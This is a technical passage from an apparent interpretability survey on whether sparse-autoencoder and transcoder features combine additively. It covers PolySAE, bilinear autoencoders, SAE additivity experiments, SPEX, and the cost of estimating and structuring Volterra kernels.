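Transcoders are useful for tracing computation because they make the connections between features simple. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) shows that an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. This dot product is the same for every input, and the only nonlinearity is in the thresholds that determine which features are active.

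Anthropic's attribution graphs of 2025 extend this approach to whole prompts. They use transcoders whose features can write to several later layers, and hold attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt. Because the transcoders are imperfect, the graph includes an error term for each layer and token, equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's output. These terms make the graph reproduce the model's output exactly on that prompt. An error term can affect later features, but the graph does not show what produced it.

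A transcoder's error can include a linear part, so the size of the error does not measure how much nonlinear computation the transcoder missed. The error of a fully trained skip transcoder is entirely nonlinear in the layer's input, because W_skip would capture anything that a linear function of that input could predict.

We learn more from splitting a transcoder's error this way than from splitting an SAE's error, because the nonlinear part of an SAE's error comes only from the SAE. The nonlinear part of a transcoder's error is the nonlinear residue of the MLP's output minus that of the transcoder's output, so it contains information about both the network and the transcoder.

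The features that reduce this error are often close copies of the filter-and-threshold units already in the MLP's weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both have cosine similarities above 0.7 with those of one hidden unit in the original MLP. Neuron features account for over half of all feature activations in late layers.

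However, a transcoder can have low error without finding the right units. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 hidden units in each MLP layer can be active at once. They then trained a transcoder on one layer, with the same number of features and the same sparsity. Its normalised error was 0.01, compared with 0.038 for an SAE trained on the layer's output. But the average cosine similarity between a hidden unit's output direction and the closest one in the dictionary was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE.

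## Do dictionary features add up, or do they interact?

Adding products of feature strengths to an SAE's decoder barely changes its reconstruction error, so such products do not seem to account for much of what SAEs miss. Interactions matter more for the model's behaviour, though how much depends on the experiment. A sum of separate effects explained about 92–98% of the variation in the model's output when researchers removed random subsets of 16 features from an activation, but only 36% when they switched on random subsets of 16 steering directions.

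### Products of features in the decoder

An ordinary SAE decoder gives each feature a fixed direction, whatever other features are active. Koromilas and colleagues argue that it therefore cannot distinguish "Starbucks" from a passage that happens to mention stars and coffee, unless the dictionary has a separate feature for the company. Their PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds second- and third-order terms to the decoder:

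x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here z is the list of feature strengths, z ⊗ z lists all products of two strengths, and z ⊗ z ⊗ z lists all products of three. In Volterra terms, A, B and Γ hold the first-, second- and third-order kernels, and λ₂ and λ₃ are learned numbers that scale the second- and third-order terms.

With 16,384 features, B would need coefficients for 134 million different products. Koromilas and colleagues avoid this by first projecting the feature strengths onto a smaller set of directions, p = Uᵀz, and using the same projections at every order. For GPT-2 small, p has 768 entries, and the decoder squares and cubes only the first 64:

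x̂ = b + C₁p + λ₂C₂(p₁², …, p₆₄²) + λ₃C₃(p₁³, …, p₆₄³)

The columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, and the matrices C₁, C₂ and C₃ turn the results into directions in activation space. This makes the SAE only about 3% larger.

Suppose the strengths of "star" and "coffee" are a and b, and the projection p₁ is 0.6a + 0.8b. Then p₁² = 0.36a² + 0.96ab + 0.64b². At strength 1, "star" alone gives 0.36, "coffee" alone gives 0.64, and both together give 1.96, so the interaction is 0.96. A single squared projection always contains the squares of individual features along with their product, but combining several squared projections with opposite signs can cancel the squares.

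Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three kinds of SAE for each. The table averages over the three kinds:

| Model | Squared error, SAE | Squared error, PolySAE | F1, SAE | F1, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 66% | 78% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.04 | 67% | 76% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 68% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.62 | 1.66 | 64% | 68% |

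F1 is a classifier score that penalises both false alarms and misses. Here each classifier uses the strength of a single feature to identify, for example, the language of a text or the profession in a biography. The average F1 rises by 8 percentage points, from 66% to 75%.

The classifiers use feature strengths, not their products, so PolySAE's higher F1 means its encoder has learned different features. Part of the gain comes from concentrating information in one feature, since PolySAE's average advantage falls from 8.3 to 5.5 points when the classifiers use five features instead of one.

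The products may not account for the whole gain either. On GPT-2 small, requiring the columns of U to be perpendicular raised F1 from 75.0% to 77.9% without adding any parameters. All the versions in this comparison included the products, so the comparison does not isolate their effect.

### What an unchanged error implies

A PolySAE with λ₂ = λ₃ = 0 is an ordinary SAE, so the best PolySAE must reconstruct its training data at least as well as the best ordinary SAE. However, PolySAE's error on new data was slightly higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, the same in two and lower in three. The increases probably reflect the difficulty of training PolySAE.

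If products of features made up a large part of what SAEs miss, the extra terms should have reduced the error. PolySAE's low rank limits how many interactions it can represent, so it could still be missing many weak ones. But on GPT-2 small, a version without the low-rank restriction had a higher error (0.58) than PolySAE (0.55) or the ordinary SAE (0.52).

An interaction in one dictionary can also be a linear feature in another. Suppose that a and b are each 0 or 1 and the activation is

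ad₁ + bd₂ + abd₃.

An ordinary SAE can reconstruct this exactly with a third feature, with direction d₃, that is active only when a and b are both on. PolySAE can do the same with two features and a product. Whether the activation is a plain sum of features therefore depends on whether we count "Starbucks" as a feature. PolySAE's results are consistent with this, since the extra terms changed which features the dictionary learned but did not visibly shrink the nonlinear residue left after predicting the activation linearly from the feature strengths.

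### Do the learned products mean anything?

Koromilas and colleagues measure how strongly two features interact by the size of the coefficients on their product. On GPT-2 small, this measure had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features were active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of feature strengths in an ordinary SAE. They conclude that the products capture how meanings combine, largely independently of how often features occur together.

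The comparison is less informative than it looks, because we would expect a low correlation whether the interactions were meaningful or arbitrary. Most feature strengths are zero on most tokens, so their covariance depends on joint activity almost by definition, while a decoder coefficient need not depend on frequency at all. The low-rank form also assigns a coefficient to every pair of features, including pairs that are never active together, and the data don't directly constrain the coefficients for those pairs.

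Ratings of feature pairs are more direct evidence. The 10,000 most active features form about 50 million pairs, of which 292,361 had a non-negligible interaction strength. Koromilas and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 70,000 of these pairs from 0 to 1 by how well the interaction matched the concept suggested by its two features. It rated 8,550 of them, or 12%, above 0.9. The strength of this evidence depends on how often GPT-4o-mini would rate randomly paired features that highly, since a language model can often find a plausible link between two words.

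Finally, they steered GPT-2 small by adding the directions of two features to its activations. When the features were "Canada" and "oil" and the prompt was about a controversial cross-border pipeline, the PolySAE directions produced "Keystone XL", while those of an ordinary SAE produced "Trans Mountain". Steering with the PolySAE directions made the intended word more likely than no steering for all 27 such concepts tested, and more likely than steering with the SAE directions for 21 of them. But the steering vector was the sum of the two features' linear directions and left out the product term. The experiment supports the claim that PolySAE learns better linear features, but does not show whether its product terms affect behaviour.

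### Predicting an SAE's error from products

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) starts from a similar idea, the "dual encoding" hypothesis that an activation encodes both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" but anxiety next to "diagnosis".

To test this, Claflin trained an SAE on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and then used its feature strengths fᵢ to predict its error. The predictor, called a factorisation machine, has a linear part and a part built from products. It gives each feature a learned vector vᵢ and computes, for each coordinate,

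½[(Σ vᵢfᵢ)² − Σ (vᵢfᵢ)²].

If two features contribute 2 and 3, this is ½(25 − 13) = 6, their product. Subtracting the squares removes single-feature effects, which PolySAE's squared projections include. The result passes through a small network with a ReLU, so the final output also contains higher-order terms. Claflin acknowledges that the method does not separate them.

The factorisation machine reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, but its linear part supplied 95.5% of the correction, measured by magnitude. This part probably improved on the SAE's decoder, which is also a linear function of the feature strengths, because Claflin limited the SAE to its 250 strongest features in this comparison. The limit raised the SAE's error from 0.136 to 0.367, so the linear part may largely have been refitting the decoder to fewer features.

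Training all the parts together worked better, with an error 41% below that of the SAE alone. Claflin also measured how far the model's predictions shifted when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. The added linear part reduced this shift by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. The nonlinear part achieved a lot with only 3% of the parameters, but the linear part alone provided almost all of the same benefit.

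Claflin's behavioural evidence for interactions is suggestive but thin. Fixing one combined feature at different values changed the model's preference for certain words, and the change depended jointly on formality and emotion (p = 0.027). Claflin chose this feature from 7,500 because it was the most sensitive to those two properties.

### Features that are quadratic in the activation

A bilinear autoencoder multiplies coordinates of the activation x instead of feature strengths. In the original version, from *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025), each feature has the form (l · x)(r · x), like a hidden unit in a bilinear MLP. The autoencoder reconstructs all products xᵢxⱼ instead of x itself.

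For x = (1, 2), the table contains 1, 2, 2 and 4. It is the same for x = (−1, −2), so the reconstruction loses the overall sign of the activation. For the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small, the table would have 589,824 entries. Dooms and Gauderis avoid computing it by writing the squared error as

fᵀKf − 2fᵀf + (x · x)²,

where f is the list of feature strengths and K contains the dot products between the features' coefficient tables. They compare this to the "kernel trick" of machine learning. There, the word "kernel" means a measure of similarity and has nothing to do with Volterra kernels.

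Quadratic features suit curved shapes. The feature x₁² + x₂² equals 1 at every point of a circle of radius 1, so it detects the whole circle, whereas the SAE in the earlier circle example needed many directions. But because its value is the same all the way round, it can't distinguish points on the circle. If the circle represents days of the week, the feature shows that the token is a day but not which one. To find out which day, we have to project the activation onto the feature's plane. Dooms and Gauderis find such subspaces from the autoencoder's weights alone, and in one of them the first digits of years form an off-centre circle.

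In later work, Dooms and colleagues compared three kinds of quadratic features on Qwen 3.5. The most restricted kind squares a single projection, the next combines a few squared projections, and the last can be any quadratic function. In every layer tested, reconstruction error was highest for the first kind and lowest for the last. Some improvement was expected, because each kind includes the more restricted ones as special cases. Five dimensions captured most features of the middle kind well, which is better evidence that many features need more than one direction.

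Dooms and colleagues also compared autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity. Individual features matched by only 15–50%, but the space of quadratic functions they covered matched by over 90% when the sparsity levels were similar. If ordinary SAEs vary in the same way, a list of interacting pairs from one dictionary may not apply to another.

"Second-order" therefore has a different meaning in each of these models:

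| Model | What it multiplies together | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| PolySAE | Strengths of SAE features | The activation |
| Claflin's factorisation machine | Strengths of SAE features | The SAE's error |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Coordinates of the activation | Products of those coordinates |
| Bilinear MLP | Coordinates of the layer's input | The layer's output |

We cannot convert a quadratic share in one row into a quadratic share in another, because feature strengths pass through a threshold. The product of two feature strengths is therefore not a quadratic function of the activation, and it may consist mostly of high-order terms, by the earlier argument about rare features.

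### Switching features on and off

Features can add up in an activation without having additive effects on behaviour, as the earlier toy network showed. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) test this directly in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they take the 16 strongest SAE features at one layer and token, keep a random subset, and subtract the contributions of the others from the activation. Everything else in the activation stays fixed, including the SAE's error, so keeping all 16 features leaves the activation unchanged. They then run the rest of the model and record one number, such as how much higher it scores the correct verb form than the wrong one.

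The measured number is a function of 16 on/off inputs, so, as before, everything beyond the linear terms consists of products of different inputs. If each feature is on half the time, we can replace each input by u = 1 when the feature is on and u = −1 when it is off. All products of different u's then average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, so they play the role that Hermite polynomials play for Gaussian inputs. We can write the response as

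g = c₀ + Σ cᵢuᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + …,

and its variance is the sum of the squared coefficients other than c₀. This is a Wiener series, and its random input is a set of 16 coin tosses. The SAE Additivity Residual of order r, or SARᵣ, is the share of the variance that comes from orders above r.

For example, take two features and suppose that the output is 0 with both off, 1 with only a on, 2 with only b on, and 5 with both on. The Wiener series is

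g = 2 + uₐ + 1.5u_b + 0.5uₐu_b.

The variance is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5, so SAR₁ is 0.25/3.5, or about 7%. Yet the joint effect is 5, well above the separate effects' sum of 3. The Volterra form, a + 2b + 2ab, puts this whole interaction in the 2ab term, while the Wiener form puts much of it in the linear terms. For the same reason, the pure product ab considered earlier has a SAR₁ of only 33%. A small SAR₁ therefore means that a sum of effects works well on average over the random subsets, but the features may still interact.

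### How nearly additive are the effects?

Ma and colleagues measured six behaviours in three models, using 1,000 prompts for each of the 18 combinations. The behaviours included copying a name, recalling a fact and choosing a pronoun. The median SAR₁ ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%:

| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
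| Gendered pronouns | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Factual recall | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Identifying an indirect object | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

Ma and colleagues estimated these figures by fitting a first-order model to the outputs for 256 subsets of features and measuring its error on another 128. They fitted a separate model for each prompt, so a feature can have different effects in different prompts without raising SAR₁. SAR₁ also excludes interactions with other tokens or with features outside the chosen 16, because the experiment holds those tokens and features fixed.

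Adding products of two features improved the predictions in all 18 settings. Rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of unseen subsets, rose from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. The subset that the model predicted to have the largest output fell short of the true maximum by an average of 2.7% of the output's range without the products and 0.5% with them. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 products of two features with 120 randomly chosen products of three, the rankings were worse in every setting, so the improvement did not come simply from having more coefficients.

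The share due to orders above 2 is probably smaller than it appears, because the pairwise model fits 137 coefficients to only 256 data points. For a least-squares fit with p coefficients and N random inputs, the expected error on new data is roughly (N − 1)/(N − p − 1) times that of the best possible fit. This factor is 7.2 for N = 160 and 2.2 for N = 256. The measured errors fell by nearly the same ratio, from 3.1% of the variance with 160 subsets to 0.9% with 256. With unlimited data, the error should therefore be about 0.4%, and pairs of features would account for roughly nine tenths of the interaction variance in a typical setting.

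The low figures also depend on where and how strongly one intervenes. In Mistral 7B, SAR₁ for factual recall was 27% at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24. SAR₁ was lower at the latest layer tested than at the earliest in eight of nine comparisons, all except name copying in Llama. One reason is that fewer nonlinear layers remain after a late intervention. Removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered SAR₁ in eight of nine settings, just as x + x³ is closer to linear when x is small. Choosing more features tends to raise SAR₁. At one layer of Gemma 3 1B, SAR₁ for comparing numbers rose from 4.6% with six features to 8.7% with 20.

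### Are SAE features special in this respect?

Ma and colleagues tested whether effects add equally well for any set of directions by replacing the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them that spanned the same space and had the same sum. The median SAR₁ was higher for the mixtures than for the SAE features in all 18 settings, although in a few the two were almost equal. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, it was 12.0% for the mixtures and 2.2% for the SAE features.

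For Gaussian inputs, rotating the coordinates leaves each order's share unchanged. For on/off inputs, rotation can change the shares because the choice of directions determines which activations the experiment tests. Suppose the later layers compute a separate nonlinear function of each feature and add the results. Switching individual features on and off then gives perfectly additive effects, since a single on/off input can only have a linear effect, but switching mixtures of features on and off would reveal interactions. The lower SAR₁ for SAE features therefore suggests that the later layers process them somewhat separately.

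Differences in size could also explain part of the gap between the features and the mixtures. The 16 original contributions vary in size, and mixing tends to even them out. If one feature dominates the output, most of the variance comes from a single on/off input and is automatically first-order. A comparison that kept the sizes equal would separate this effect from how the later layers process the features.

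A good reconstruction does not guarantee additive effects. Ma and colleagues measured how often the first-order model gave the wrong sign for the effect of removing features in six SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma 3 1B. The error rate was almost unrelated to FVU, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01. This makes sense because FVU measures the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the experiment holds that part fixed.

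### Steering with several features at once

Interactions were much larger when Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each belonging to a different layer, and switched random combinations of them on. The output was the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. They used 512 combinations to fit the models and another 512 to test them:

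| Model | Unexplained variance | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 64% | 0.587 |
| Pairwise | 39% | 0.779 |

After the same correction for the limited number of combinations, the shares are about 38% for the linear part, 34% for pairs and 28% for higher orders.

Several differences from the removal experiment could explain why the effects are so far from additive here. A direction added at layer 12 changes the activations that the directions at later layers act on. The added directions may also move the activation further from its usual range. And accuracy changes only when the model's top answer flips, so it is a sum of step functions rather than a smooth score.

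The pairwise model had larger errors on new combinations than the first-order model in five of the 14 subjects, with law the worst case. Each subject had only 100 questions, so one changed answer shifted the accuracy by a percentage point. Someone choosing a combination of steering directions for one narrow task may therefore need to test the combination itself.

### Finding interactions among hundreds of inputs

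With 16 features, one can fit all 120 pairs. With hundreds of inputs, a full search becomes impractical, but one can look for the few interactions that matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this for words, sentences or image patches. It masks them in various combinations, records the model's output, and expands that output in the same products of ±1 inputs that Ma and colleagues use. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately attribute positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" individually, while SPEX attributes the positive effect to the pair.

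SPEX avoids testing each possible interaction separately by choosing masks that sort the unknown coefficients into groups, so that each measurement gives only the sum of a group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one large coefficient. To find which interaction that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the measurements with some words switched between masked and unmasked. Switching a word reverses the coefficient's sign if the interaction includes that word, and has no effect otherwise, so the pattern of reversals shows which words the interaction includes. SPEX switches words in combinations taken from an error-correcting code, which reduces the number of repeats and allows for some wrong signs.

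Kang and colleagues chose this expansion over the Volterra form, which uses plain products of 0/1 inputs, because it is less sensitive to noise. A Volterra coefficient for five words adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so if the noise in each output is independent, the coefficient has 32 times the noise variance of a single output. The coefficients in SPEX are averages over many masks. One can still convert the result to the Volterra form.

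SPEX handles around 1,000 inputs, and its predictions for masked texts were up to 20% more accurate than those of methods that don't model interactions. On one question that required combining facts from a 128-sentence text, its largest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs and interactions among up to five of them, according to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in *ProxySPEX*. Their method needs about a tenth as many runs because it uses a further regularity. When a group of words has a large interaction, the smaller groups made by dropping one word usually have one too. In samples from two tasks, this was true of more than 80% of the smaller groups. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to imitate the model's outputs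 and extracts the interactions from them. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

Butler and colleagues also applied the method inside a network, switching attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B on and off and measuring accuracy on history questions. Interactions made up a larger share of the variance in the last three layers than in the first three, and most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer. Those heads work in parallel, so their interactions must arise in later computation. For SAE features, Ma and colleagues found that interactions usually shrink with depth. The two results are hard to compare because switching off a head affects every token in the text, while Ma and colleagues changed the activation of a single token.

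No large study of SAE features has used SPEX or ProxySPEX, although both accept any set of parts that can be switched on and off. Their success would depend on how the interactions are distributed. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if there are many interactions of similar size. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, ProxySPEX's trees did poorly when interactions among many parts appeared without interactions among subsets of those parts.

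## How fast do the kernels grow, and what makes them manageable?

For the 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 small activation, a quadratic kernel has 295,296 distinct coefficients per output, and a cubic kernel has about 76 million. The methods for estimating kernels this large all assume some structure in the kernel, and several of those assumptions suit engineers' signals better than network activations. Measuring how much of a layer is quadratic or cubic can take far less data than identifying which products of coordinates are responsible.

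### Counting the products

A product of order n is fixed by how often each input appears in it. We can write it as n dots, with d − 1 bars separating the d inputs. For three inputs, ••||• stands for x₁²x₃. The row has d + n − 1 symbols, and choosing which n of them are dots determines the product. The number of distinct products is therefore

C(d + n − 1, n) = (d + n − 1)! / (n! (d − 1)!).

With two inputs and order 2, this gives C(3, 2) = 3, for x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². Adding an extra input that always equals 1 lets us count all orders up to n at once, because lower-order terms can then be written as products of order n, such as 1 · 1 · x₁ for x₁. The total is C(d + n, n). *Sparse Volterra and Polynomial Regression Models* (Kekatos and Giannakis, 2011) gives both formulas.

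| Inputs | Quadratic coefficients per output | Cubic coefficients per output |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 295,296 | 76 million |
| 4,096 (Mistral 7B) | 8.4 million | 11.5 billion |
| 768,000 (1,000 tokens of 768 numbers) | 295 billion | 75 quadrillion |

For an activation of width d, a symmetric kernel of order n has about dⁿ/n! distinct coefficients when d is much larger than n. Doubling the width multiplies the number of quadratic coefficients by about 4 and the number of cubic coefficients by about 8. Going from order 2 to order 3 multiplies the number of coefficients by 257 at a width of 768 and by 1,366 at a width of 4,096.

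An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so its quadratic kernels have 227 million coefficients in total. Writing them out takes 48 times as many numbers as listing the layer's weights.

The last row of the table overstates the problem, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. An attention head without softmax has an order-3 kernel. With GPT-2 small's dimensions, four 768 × 64 matrices (196,608 numbers in total) determine that kernel completely, however long the text is.

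### Storing, estimating and reading a kernel

At 32 bits per coefficient, a cubic kernel takes 303 megabytes for 768 inputs and 46 gigabytes for 4,096. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs would need about 188 terabytes. Belrose and Rigg conclude that, for activations with tens of thousands of dimensions, computing the coefficients analytically is feasible only up to order 2.

We rarely have to store the whole table, though. If the activation function is smooth, like GELU, each entry of an MLP layer's order-n Volterra kernel is a sum with one term per hidden unit. Each term is a number times a product of n of that unit's input weights, so we can compute any single entry directly from the weights.

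Estimating a kernel from data is harder. By the rule used earlier for least-squares fits, the error on new data is about 1% above the best possible when there are 100 samples per coefficient. The table counts all coefficients up to the given order:

| Fit | Coefficients, 768 inputs | Tokens needed | Coefficients, 4,096 inputs | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 769 | 77,000 | 4,097 | 410,000 |
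| Quadratic | 296,065 | 30 million | 8.4 million | 840 million |
| Cubic | 76 million | 7.6 billion | 11.5 billion | 1.1 trillion |

These figures are optimistic for real activations, whose heavy tails make products of several coordinates very uneven.

Memory and computing time can become the limit before the amount of data does. The handwritten digits that Belrose and Rigg studied have 784 pixels and so 307,720 quadratic terms. The covariance matrix of these terms has 95 billion entries, too many to fit in the memory of an H100 graphics card. Solving the equations takes time proportional to the cube of the number of terms, or about d⁶ for d pixels, so doubling the number of pixels would multiply the time by about 64.

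The difficulty disappears for independent standard Gaussian inputs, because the only nonzero entries of the matrix are the variances, which are 2 for squares and 1 for products of different inputs.

For GPT-2 small, a full quadratic fit would need a matrix of about 350 gigabytes, which could be split across several graphics cards. The same matrix can be used for all 768 outputs. A cubic fit would need a matrix of about 23 million gigabytes.

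Even if we know every coefficient exactly, the kernel is still hard to interpret. A single coefficient on x₁₇x₄₀₂ means little because the coordinates of an activation usually have no meaning individually. At order 2, we can rotate the axes and write the kernel as a weighted sum of at most 768 squares, as Pearce and colleagues did for bilinear layers. At order 3, most kernels in 768 inputs need at least 98,689 cubes, because a cubic kernel has about 75.8 million coefficients and each cube (v · x)³ has only 768 adjustable numbers.

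### The polynomial kernel trick

Franz and Schölkopf avoid the coefficient table with the polynomial kernel trick, where "kernel" means a measure of similarity between two inputs. For example, the dot product of the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 5, and its square is 25. Listing all products of two coordinates for each input gives (1, 2, 2, 4) and (9, 3, 3, 1), and the dot product of these lists is also 9 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 25. Squaring the original dot product therefore compares all the quadratic terms without listing them.

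With N data points, a best-fitting polynomial of degree p has the form

f(x) = Σ aⱼ k(x, xⱼ), where k(x, x′) = 1 + x · x′ + (x · x′)² + … + (x · x′)ᵖ.

The fit has only N unknown weights aⱼ, whatever the degree. Keeping just the (x · xⱼ)² terms gives its second-order Volterra part. The stepwise procedure described earlier then gives the Wiener terms, still without listing any coefficients.

The kernel trick requires an N × N matrix, where N is the number of data points. *Tensor Network Kernel Machines for Nonlinear System Identification* (Batselier, 2026) notes that solving for P coefficients directly takes time proportional to P³, while the kernel trick takes time proportional to N³. The trick is therefore faster only when there are fewer data points than coefficients, and then the data cannot determine all the coefficients. Many polynomials fit equally well, so the method needs another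 rule for selecting one.

Franz and Schölkopf predicted each pixel of a photograph from its 24 neighbours, as they had with their pictures of lines. The mean squared error fell from 1,070 for the linear model to 957 at order 2, 415 at order 3, 98.5 at order 4 and 18.5 at order 5. They concluded that interactions up to order 5 are important in natural images. But they again measured the error on the patches used for fitting, of which there were 8,056. A polynomial of degree 4 in 24 inputs has 20,475 coefficients, so from order 4 onwards the model could fit even random pixel values, and only the fall up to order 3 is good evidence of interactions.

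When data are scarce, the choice of similarity measure determines which terms the fit favours. *A novel Multiplicative Polynomial Kernel for Volterra series identification* (Dalla Libera, Carli and Pillonetto, 2019) shows this for the common choice (1 + x · x′)³ and the system x₁³ + x₁²x₂ + 0.5. The method penalises the coefficient of x₁³ six times as heavily as that of x₁x₂, although the system contains x₁³ and not x₁x₂. The paper's alternative multiplies three linear similarity measures, each with adjustable weights for the inputs, so it can learn, for example, that x₂ never appears squared. But it still needs an N × N matrix, and tuning the weights can end in a local optimum.

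### Assuming that most coefficients are zero

In sparse regression, we assume that only a few products matter, but we don't need to know which. The usual method, the Lasso, adds a penalty proportional to the absolute value of each coefficient, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Kekatos and Giannakis point out that the kernel trick cannot do this, because its penalty shrinks coefficients without removing them.

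For second-order systems with s nonzero coefficients and L independent, uniformly distributed inputs, the number of samples needed provably grows roughly as s log⁴ L, or as s² log L if the inputs are successive values of one signal. In both cases, it depends on the number of possible products of inputs only through the logarithm.

The constants in such proofs are large. For a signal with a memory of 100 steps and ten nonzero coefficients, the theorem requires more than 6 million samples, although there are only 5,151 unknowns. Sparse methods need far fewer in practice. In a simulated third-order system with 48 nonzero coefficients out of 364, a weighted version of the Lasso gave reasonable estimates from fewer than 364 samples.

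A simulated genetics study tests whether sparse regression also finds the right terms. Kekatos and Giannakis generated a trait for 600 individuals from 9 single genetic markers and 13 pairs, among 7,382 candidate terms:

| Method | Prediction error | Error in the coefficients | Terms kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (penalty on squares) | 68.1 | 82.3 | 7,382 |
| Lasso | 12.8 | 15.9 | 200 |
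| Weighted Lasso | 13.1 | 5.1 | 85 |

The Lasso predicted best, but at least 178 of the 200 terms it kept were spurious. The weighted Lasso predicted slightly worse but came much closer to the true coefficients. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a method has identified the interactions.

Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. The square of a single projection, (w · x)², has one term if an axis lies along w, but it generally has 295,296 terms in the coordinates of a 768-dimensional activation. Sparse regression on raw activations would miss this simple structure, so assuming sparsity makes more sense for dictionary features.

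### Assuming that neighbouring coefficients are similar

A physical system's response to past inputs usually changes smoothly with the delay and dies away as the delay grows. In *Regularized Nonparametric Volterra Kernel Estimation*, Birpoutsoukis, Marconato and colleagues (2017) add a penalty to the fit based on the assumption that coefficients at similar delays are correlated and those at long delays are small. They estimate the strength of both effects from the data.

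The test case was a simulated second-order system with 80 delays and 3,321 coefficients. With about 660 samples, a fifth of the number of coefficients, the method's typical error on new data was already below 10% of the output's typical size. Ordinary least squares did worse even with 1.3 samples per coefficient.

This works because delays 17 and 18 are adjacent in time. The numbering of activation coordinates and SAE features is arbitrary, so neighboring numbers don't indicate similarity. Positions in a text are ordered, so one could apply a smoothness penalty to them, but a model that copies a name from 1,000 tokens back violates the assumption that distant inputs matter less.

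### Assuming low rank

Another way to shorten the table is to build it from a few vectors. Suppose the output is a sum of R products, each of D linear functions of the inputs:

y = Σ (a₁ + b₁ · x)(a₂ + b₂ · x) … (a_D + b_D · x),

with different numbers a and vectors b in each of the R products. Multiplying out gives terms of every order up to D. With I = d + 1 numbers in each linear function, the model has D · I · R numbers instead of a table of I^D. The smallest R that reproduces the table exactly is its rank.

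A tensor network builds a large table from small ones. This suits Volterra tables because, according to *Tensor Networks for Dimensionality Reduction and Large-Scale Optimizations* (2017), one can estimate the raw tables only for short memories and few inputs. *Tensor Network alternating linear scheme for MIMO Volterra system identification* (2016) uses a chain of small tables whose total size grows in proportion to the order rather than exponentially.

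The fitting algorithm holds all but one of the linear functions in each product fixed. The output is then linear in the remaining unknowns, so ordinary least squares finds them. The algorithm cycles through the linear functions in this way until the fit stops improving. Batselier gives the computation for one such step as N · D · I · R + I³R³, with no term that grows exponentially in the order.

Kilic and Batselier (2025), in *A Fully Probabilistic Tensor Network for Regularized Volterra System Identification*, tested a version that chooses the rank itself. It starts with R = 20 and removes products that the data do not support. The data were 1,024 measurements from two connected water tanks. A third-order model with a memory of 100 steps has 176,851 distinct coefficients, but the method settled on two or three products, or at most 909 numbers. It also learned how quickly the influence of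 old inputs fades:

| Method | Error on new data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank, rank and fading learned | 0.51 | 14 seconds |
| Low rank, only rank learned | 0.69 | 13 seconds |
| Earlier tensor network, rank fixed at 48 | 0.66 | 39 seconds |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.54 | 6.5 hours |
| Multiplicative polynomial kernel with fading | 0.48 | 2 minutes |

The times for the last two methods come from earlier publications, so comparisons with them are only rough. Low rank alone did not give good predictions here, and the three best methods all used fading memory.

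Usevich, Dreesen and Ishteva (2021) warn in *Low-rank tensor recovery for Jacobian-based Volterra identification of parallel Wiener-Hammerstein systems* that the fit may miss the best solution, because alternating least squares can stop at a local optimum. They also show that the low rank comes from the system's parallel branches. If there are r branches, each made of a filter, a nonlinear function and another filter, the information in the kernels fits into a table of rank r.

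An MLP layer has a similar form, with one branch per hidden unit, so each of GPT-2 small's layers has 3,072 branches. If the activation function is smooth, the cubic Volterra kernel has a rank of at most 3,072, far below the 98,689 cubes that most cubic kernels need. This reduces a table of 76 million coefficients to about 7 million numbers, or 2.4 million if we use the kernel's symmetry, but it only recovers the layer's own weights. A shorter description would need a much lower rank, and Whipp's finding that 16 products hardly improve a linear surrogate is evidence against a very low rank.

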